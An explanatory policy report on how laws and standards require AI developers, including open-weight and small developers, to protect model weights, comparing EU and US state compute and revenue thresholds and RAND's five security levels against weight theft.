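# Security requirements for open-weight AI models and small AI developers

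## What security requirements for AI models protect

Security requirements for AI models are the laws, standards and voluntary codes that set how well developers must protect the models they build. Most centre on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. These rules suit large companies that keep their weights secret. They suit small firms less well, and they are an odd fit for developers who plan to publish their weights for anyone to download.

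### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The model's abilities come from this process rather than from rules written by hand, and they are stored in the weights. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough hardware can therefore use those abilities.

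The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training an AI model. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as radiological images, to make it better in one field or to change how it responds.

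Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same survey. Customising a finished model takes far less skill, money and computing power, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed in a report it wrote under an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded. NTIA expected the gap to widen. A thief who copies a model's weights therefore avoids the cost of building it and only has to customise it. Copying the weights is not hard once the thief has access to them, because a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

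### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model's developer publishes the weights for download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Developers may download and modify the weights, run them on their own machines and build them into commercial products under a free licence with an acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, is closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers the same underlying model under a second name, Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards,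 mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Anthropic can control who uses each version because customers never receive the weights.

Calling models like Ergo "open source", as many people do, overstates how open they are. In software, the term implies access to everything needed to study, modify and rebuild the program. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing data makes little difference to security, since the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model. Licence terms also make little difference if nobody can enforce them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence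 explicitly prohibited.

### Confidentiality, integrity and harmful use

"Securing" a model can refer to three aims, which call for different measures. Confidentiality means keeping outsiders from obtaining the weights. Integrity means keeping anyone from altering the weights unnoticed. Limiting harmful use means stopping people from using the model to develop malware or a weapon, for example.

Confidentiality gets most of the attention in security rules, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because a company may fail to notice a copy, or notice and keep quiet. The same report cites a break-in to Microsoft's email systems and research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Theft also defeats the other protections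 of a closed model, because the thief can run the weights on private hardware, out of reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. The thief is then in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open-weight model.

An attacker can also compromise a model's integrity without stealing anything. Someone who tampers with a closed model's weights on the developer's servers changes the model for every customer at once. Once a developer publishes the weights, the concern becomes tampering with copies. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivative models, according to figures from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Most are presumably honest work, but a user who downloads one needs some way to know who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. Business customers may not even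 know they have such a model, because software vendors' bills of materials, which list a product's components, often leave out the AI models inside, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

Publishing a model's weights makes the most difference to preventing harmful use. The operator of a closed model can screen requests, watch for patterns of abuse, suspend accounts, and fix a faulty safeguard for all users on the same day. It can also watermark generated text or images. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews these controls and finds that most of them depend on the developer running the model. This finding is somewhat more credible because one of the framework's two sponsors, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes frontier open-weight models itself.

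Anyone who downloads Mistral's Large 4 gets the model's refusal training but not the filters on Mistral's API. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company put the weights on Hugging Face in late October 2026. By Mistral's own tests, the model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average, but anyone who has the weights can try to train those refusals away. Mistral warned that teams who host the model themselves must build their own filters, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

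| Aim | Before the developer publishes the weights | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Makes full sense: a thief gains a working copy | Makes no sense for those weights; still applies to unreleased models |
| Integrity | Makes full sense: tampering reaches every user of the service | Still makes sense: users need to check that their copy is genuine |
| Limiting harmful use | Developer can filter, monitor, suspend and repair | Partial: safeguards built in before release, licence terms, and controls at companies that host the model |

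An open-weight developer thus has an interest in keeping its weights confidential until it releases them. A theft during that period could put the model into circulation before the developer has finished testing it or decided whether to release it.

### Small developers and open-weight developers

A small developer is one that falls below the size threshold in a given rule, and the threshold varies from rule to rule. Protecting model weights well takes hardware, software, guarded premises and specialist staff, and a company of thirty people may have no security staff at all. Direct evidence on small firms' ability to protect their weights is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states only that private companies in general may lack the resources or information to protect their models alone, because they cannot see the classified threat intelligence that governments hold. If this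 is true of the largest laboratories, it is presumably more so of start-ups, but that is an inference and nobody has measured the difference.

A company's size is becoming a poor guide to the sensitivity of what it stores. Assuming that small firms have nothing worth stealing is less safe than it was a few years ago. A small firm can use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A small firm can also start from a published model and improve it.

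Some security requirements conflict with the purpose of open-weight development. Read literally, a duty to keep weights secret prohibits releasing an open-weight model. Developers also cannot fulfill a duty to monitor how customers use a model once those customers have their own copies.

Open-weight developers and small developers overlap only partly, though policy debates often treat them as one group. Some open-weight developers are large. Amazon is among the largest companies in the world, and investors valued Mistral at $24 billion in September. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each put more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), although many of these were versions of other developers' models adapted to Nvidia's or AMD's chips. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model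 and sells access through an app, by contrast, publishes nothing and has ordinary secrets to protect. A blanket exemption for open-weight models would therefore relieve Amazon of duties that the start-up would still have to meet.

A rule that covered everyone who publishes weights would fall mostly on students, hobbyists and researchers whose models almost nobody uses. 华尔街见闻 reports that of the nearly three million public model repositories on Hugging Face, 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models with near-frontier capabilities in risky fields, to spare the rest of the open ecosystem. A rarely downloaded model could still do harm if someone has tuned it for computer intrusion, but capability seems a better filter than openness or headcount.

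### Two tensions

The first tension is over whether one security standard should apply to all developers. Much of the cost of security is fixed, so a firm with one model pays nearly as much for a monitored network and an on-call team as a firm with ten. A single standard would therefore burden the developers with the least revenue most, and could push some of them out of the market or into joining a larger company. Exempting small firms avoids this, but attackers who want a capable model will look for the least protected copy, whatever the size of its owner. If an exempt firm holds weights as sensitive as those of a covered firm, attackers can tell from the exemption which firm is the easier target. Much of the dispute is about how often exempt firms hold such weights, which is an empirical question.

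Openness brings the other tension, because its benefits are substantial and its mistakes are permanent.

Lower cost is the easiest benefit to see. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo on its standard service, against $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. In the benchmark table that Amazon (2026) published with the release, Ergo scores almost as high as Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering (74.2 to 75.2), but far lower on Amazon's own test of very long tasks (20.5 to 72.6). Many buyers evidently find the cheaper kind good enough. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models went from 7% of the traffic through a popular gateway run by the software company Vercel in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Customers choose a gateway in order to switch between models, so the market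 as a whole has probably moved less.

Open-weight models can increase competition. A firm that can download a capable model does not need hundreds of millions of dollars to enter the market, and a country whose companies can run one at home depends less on a handful of foreign suppliers. Open weights can also protect privacy, since a hospital or bank can run the model on its own premises and send no records to the developer. But as the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* points out, the organisation running the model then takes over the work of securing it, which includes access controls, monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities. Some of these organisations are less able to do that work than the developer was.

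Researchers also benefit from open weights, because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, which an API does not give. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims instead of trusting them. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, points to uses that a commercial supplier would be unlikely to serve, such as a model small enough to diagnose cassava disease on an East African farmer's phone without a signal. The economic value of these benefits is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies on this for open-weight models in particular and had to reason from figures for open science and open-source software.

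The drawback to these gains is that a developer cannot reverse an open release, whereas it can open a closed model at any time. Removing the files from Hugging Face does not delete the copies that people have already made. Mistral released an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Repairs pose a similar but less severe problem, because the developer can publish a corrected model but each user decides whether to install it.

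A model's size limits the danger somewhat, because few people own the hardware to run a trillion-parameter model. Those who rent it do so from commercial data centres, so NTIA thought takedown requests would have some force against large or heavily used models. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of the biggest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But a government with its own data centre can freely use any model it has downloaded, and the developer's caution can change the outcome only before release.

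## How rules decide which developers are covered

Lawmakers can choose which developers must protect their models based on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the company, what the model can do, or the harm that would follow if someone stole or altered it. The main laws on advanced models, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, rely mostly on computing power and company size, which are easy to check. Capability and potential harm are closer to the reason for protecting a model, but they are much harder to measure.

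### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. For the language models behind chatbots, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training program then performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter, for a total of about six. Only active parameters count, meaning those the model uses for that token. Many large models consist of separate parts and use only a few of them for any one token, so a model with a trillion parameters may take much less compute to train than its size suggests.

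The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify this measure on the grounds that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers usually plan both quantities before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a law will cover them. Outsiders have a harder time estimating it because a published model's files show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens the developer used. A regulator can instead ask how many chips the developer ran and for how long.

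Training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. One of its examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), which is over the Commission's compute threshold for general-purpose models even though it can only transcribe speech. For security, it matters more when a threshold misses a capable model. This can happen because a developer can distil a strong model into a smaller one with a fraction of the original compute, and because some models gain ability from extra computation while they answer, which isn't counted in training compute.

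A compute threshold can also reflect which developers regulators want to exempt. The European Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft to 10^23 in the final guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explained that its examples below the new threshold were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider typical of the models the law should cover.

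### Revenue and headcount

Revenue is the easiest test to apply, since an official can check it against a company's accounts without knowing anything about AI. The three US state laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so a large group cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Revenue from any line of business also counts, so a carmaker that earned enough from selling cars and trained a large enough model would face the heavier duties in its first year of AI work.

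Revenue has no direct connection with danger, and it is not a good measure of a start-up's resources, because investors often pay for training long before customers do. It also lags, so a company whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 would stay below the threshold until January 2029.

In the original version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. The act also covered some distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements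 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law, replacing spending with revenue as the measure of a developer's size and dropping the provision on distillation.

Compute spending seems a better test than revenue for deciding which developers should protect a model, because it depends on the model rather than the company's sales. It is harder to check, though, because a developer that owns its chips has no rental bill, so someone has to put a price on using them.

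None of the four laws bases coverage on headcount. It would be a weaker guide than revenue, because a few dozen people can build or hold a capable model.

### Capability and sensitivity

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. Outsiders can run these tests freely on an open-weight model, but for a closed model they depend on the access the developer grants.

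The main weakness of capability tests is that developers get full results only after training, when the weights already exist and are worth stealing. Scores also depend on the instructions, tools and fine-tuning that testers try, so a developer that puts little effort into testing may underestimate what its model can do. The Commission concluded that it could not draw up a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, although it may use benchmarks for that purpose in future.

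As a backstop, European law lets the Commission place a model in the stricter class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, regardless of its compute. This standard rises as the leading models improve. A model might fall well behind them and still be able to help someone break into a hospital's network. Theft of that model would do less harm if attackers could already download an equally capable one, but it would still do some.

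Sensitivity means how much harm would follow if an asset were stolen or altered. This test fits security best because it applies to whatever the developer stores, including a half-trained model, a version without safeguards, or a small model tuned for computer intrusion. It would also exempt a huge model that only forecasts weather. But judging sensitivity requires guessing what attackers want and what they already have. The developer is best placed to make that guess and has a financial reason to underestimate the harm. None of the four laws uses sensitivity to decide which developers it covers.

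### Thresholds in current law

The EU applies two thresholds for training compute under its AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, and may argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

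Protection against theft is one of those stricter duties. Developers of systemic-risk models must secure the model and the hardware it runs on, while developers of other general-purpose models have no cybersecurity duty under this part of the act.

The act's open-source exemption therefore has little effect on security. Developers who qualify do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model free of charge. Developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a model above 10^25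 FLOP does not reduce its developer's obligations.

Small companies get no exemption for their size either. Recital 109, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, but the duties still apply to them.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal compute threshold, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the modification of an ordinary model exceeds the cutoff, the company's duties cover only the modification. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the cutoff takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according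 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. But they show how the Commission, the sole enforcer of these provisions, intends to apply the act.

The US state laws set a much higher compute threshold. California's SB 53, unofficially reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in revenue is a "large frontier developer". New York and Illinois adopted these definitions almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's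 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must describe how the developer prevents people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights. This is the only provision in these laws on protecting weights, and it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

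Civil penalties apply to the same companies. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the version of Illinois's SB 315 that the state Senate passed has the same limits. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent yearly audits, and it requires them only for large developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

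| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | None | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
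| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits start 1 January 2028 |

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the California date. The start date for transparency reporting in Illinois is somewhat uncertain. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* put it in 2028, along with the audits. The enacted text applies the 2028 date to the frameworks and audits but gives no separate start date for the short report on each new model. A cautious developer would be ready to publish that report in January 2027.

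Federal law has not displaced any of the state acts. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI statute (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Since then, the main attempts to override state laws have come from the executive branch. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override some of them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law (Broadband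 Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Congress could preempt state AI laws by statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state acts. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast, though the full text was not yet public. Her party will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which makes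 this weaker preemption more likely than it was in July.

### Three developers under four laws

Suppose that three developers offer models in the EU and in all three states. The figures below are invented.

Developer A trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Developer B, which has revenue of $80 million a year, trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Developer C downloads A's published model and fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens. The fine-tuning adds 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a three-thousandth of what A used.

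| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^21 FLOP added to A's model |
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and training-data summary; documentation and an EU representative too, unless A qualifies as open source | All general-purpose duties, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No duties as a model developer |
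| California | None | Short report on each model, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | None |
| New York, from 2027 | None | Short report on each model, incident reports within 72 hours, no misleading claims | None |
| Illinois, from 2027 | None | Short report on each model, incident reports within 72 hours, no misleading claims, whistleblower protection | None |

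A's model is just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training it on another 3.4 trillion tokens, about 11% more text, would take it past the threshold and legally require A to protect the weights, although the model would hardly be more dangerous. Any numerical threshold produces such cases, and this one also gives A a reason to stop training slightly early.

B's position differs most between the EU and the three states. In the EU, it must secure its model against theft despite its modest revenue, even if it decides to publish the weights. In the three states, it does not even have to describe how it protects its weights, because it is not a large developer. It would have to report stolen weights there as a critical safety incident only once the theft had led to death or injury.

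B's revenue of $80 million is also a poor measure of what it can afford. Training its model would take about 84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $170 million, more than two years of B's revenue, so investors must have paid much of it. B would have been a large developer under New York's original test of $100 million in compute spending.

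C has no obligations under any of these provisions, and would have to fine-tune on more than 10 trillion tokens to pass the EU's one-third threshold. If C had started from B's model instead, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If B had not disclosed its training compute, C would have to use a third of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold one-twelfth as high. An open-weight developer that publishes its training compute therefore lets others use more compute to modify its model before they reach the threshold.

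Under the state laws, C's fine-tuned copy of B's model might count as a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", and C has used very little. Illinois's definition is less explicit, though the natural reading is the same. C could therefore remove the model's safeguards or tune it for computer intrusion and still not be a frontier developer.

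### How a fixed compute line goes out of date

A compute threshold set today will correspond to more capable models in three years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the trend continues, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will weaken as follows.

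| Halving time | Compute needed after three years to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today | Time until developer A's 9 × 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 17 months |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 28 months |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 49 months |

California adopted its threshold in September 2025. On the middle estimate, a developer with A's budget could match the models the threshold was meant to cover by January 2028, when Illinois's frameworks and audits begin. On the slowest estimate, it could not do so until late 2029.

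The true range is probably wider than these figures suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran small experiments on individual improvements from the same period and could account for only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They attributed most of the rest to improvements that help more at larger scale, and concluded that progress on small models had been far slower than people assumed. If they are right, developers well below a compute threshold catch up more slowly than the table implies. Distillation helps these developers catch up faster, but neither study measures its effect.

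A fixed compute threshold will also cover more developers over time. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers will train models with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, including some models that are no longer close to the best. The law will then cover those models but miss others that were trained with less compute and can do as much damage.

All four laws provide for some form of review, but none adjusts its threshold automatically. The Commission must change the European threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then decides whether to act. Yearly reports with any recommended changes begin in 2028 in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it will fall to less than a third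 of its present level before California's first recommendations could plausibly have been enacted and in force for a year.

### The case for simple lines

Supporters of these thresholds can concede most of these faults and still defend them. A developer needs to know before it starts training whether a law will apply, and a regulator with a small staff needs a test it can apply without a laboratory. California's SB 53 reflects these needs by requiring officials who propose new definitions to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue do well on all three criteria, while capability does worse and sensitivity does worst.

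Simple thresholds are also easy for states to copy, which helps companies that operate in several of them. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at the December debate that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most. The three states largely agree on which frontier developers to cover, though their deadlines and audit rules differ. Utah's failed HB 286 used the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

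Larger companies are also better able to comply. A company with $500 million in revenue can hire auditors and a security team, while one with $5 million may produce little more than paperwork under the same requirements. California's legislators said in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation might then be necessary.

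This argument is strong for audits, quarterly summaries and published frameworks, which cost about the same however much a company earns. It is weaker for protecting the weights. A developer that can raise $170 million to train a model can presumably set aside some of it for security, and a thief gains as much from B's weights as from those of an equally capable model owned by a company ten times its size.

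The European approach to deciding which developers are covered is better than the American one. It uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a first filter, lets developers contest the result, allows officials to add a capable model that falls below the threshold, and bases the security duty on the model rather than the company's revenue. However, it gives developers less certainty, because the Commission can still add a model that stays below the threshold. The power to add models also helps only if officials learn about a small developer's model before someone steals it, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify them.

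## What a security floor requires at each level

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to secure them, but "secure" could mean anything from a strong password on a cloud account to a windowless room with guards. A security floor, the minimum protection that every developer in a class must have, has to be more specific. To set one, the rule-maker identifies the asset to protect and the attacker to stop, chooses controls that would stop that attacker, and decides how someone will check that the controls work.

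If a security rule lists controls without naming an attacker, nobody can tell whether the controls are enough. Suppose a start-up needs to protect the weights file of an unreleased model that is good at finding software flaws. A second login step will probably stop a teenager trying leaked passwords, but it won't stop an employee bribed by a rival, who can already log in. To stop the employee, the firm needs a system in which no single person can copy the weights. It can test that system by paying an outsider to attempt the theft from an employee's account.

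### Five levels, defined by attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND set out five security levels. They cover only the theft or copying of frontier models' weights, not tampering or misuse through a legitimate service. Each level has a definition, which names the attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum controls a system at that level would need. Each benchmark includes the controls of the levels below it.

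| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Representative controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at everyone | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Restricted software interface to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
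| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A small firm can meet much of SL1 by renting from a large cloud provider. RAND advises firms at this stage against building their own security tools, which are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. SL2 consists mostly of well-known good practice, but the firm has to apply it everywhere and have qualified staff available at all times. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

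At SL3, researchers no longer handle the weights file directly. They send requests to a small, heavily checked program that runs the model and returns the results. An elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tries to break in and tests what a disloyal employee could do.

At SL4, the developer does not rely on software alone at the most critical points. One control uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a cap of one megabyte per second, copying a 1.1-terabyte model would take about 13 days, while the same connection could carry about 500 chatbot answers of 2,000 characters every second. An attacker who goes unnoticed for 13 days still gets the file, so the cap protects the weights only if monitoring detects the theft before then. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this control. Some considered it extremely useful, with little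 loss of productivity, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

SL4 also calls for confidential computing where it is available. The chip decrypts the weights only inside its own protected memory, so an attacker who controls the host computer sees encrypted data.

### Where the levels come from

RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 18 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. The others came from government, the security industry and insider-threat research. None of the groups it lists represents small developers.

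The researchers collected 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories that range from attacking outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. A method made the list if they found a real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five kinds of attacker. The scores assume the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection.

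RAND used these scores to place each control at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method that the control blocks (a score above 1). Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker kinds of attacker and higher for at least one of the two state-level kinds, so a developer that only wants to stop criminals can ignore those eight. RAND then adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation, partly because controls interact and a firm needs a backup when one fails.

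This is a sensible way to organise expert opinion, but it doesn't measure how well the levels work. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the published scores are rough averages of what they said. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. No one attacked a system built to one of the benchmarks, so the claim that the SL3 list stops a criminal syndicate is a prediction.

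Each score also applies to a single operation. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one theft. A firm that would probably stop any particular gang may therefore still lose its weights if many gangs try.

The lists of controls will also go out of date sooner than the definitions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources of their own. The 2024 study, which Nevo co-wrote, scored what attackers could do at the time. If criminals can now do what only intelligence agencies could do in 2024, a firm with every control on the SL3 list no longer has SL3 security. A law that copied the list would therefore need regular revision. Specifying the kind of attacker a firm must stop would avoid this, but the law would be harder to enforce.

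### A proposal to make the levels compulsory

The 2024 scale doesn't indicate which models need which level. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, outlines a law, SAFE-AI, that would. Congress would give a restructured Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, the power to set security requirements for high-risk general-purpose models, inspect developers and punish violations.

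SAFE-AI combines prescriptive and outcome-based standards. Prescriptive standards specify which controls a developer must install and how. Outcome-based standards set a result, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. The baseline could correspond roughly to SL3 and the outcomes to SL3 and SL4, so even the strictest tier would be below SL5.

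| Tier | Training compute | Illustrative requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Baseline controls and outcome-based standards against state attackers; regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | Baseline controls; yearly audit |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10^23 FLOP | Registration and baseline controls; the developer certifies its own compliance |

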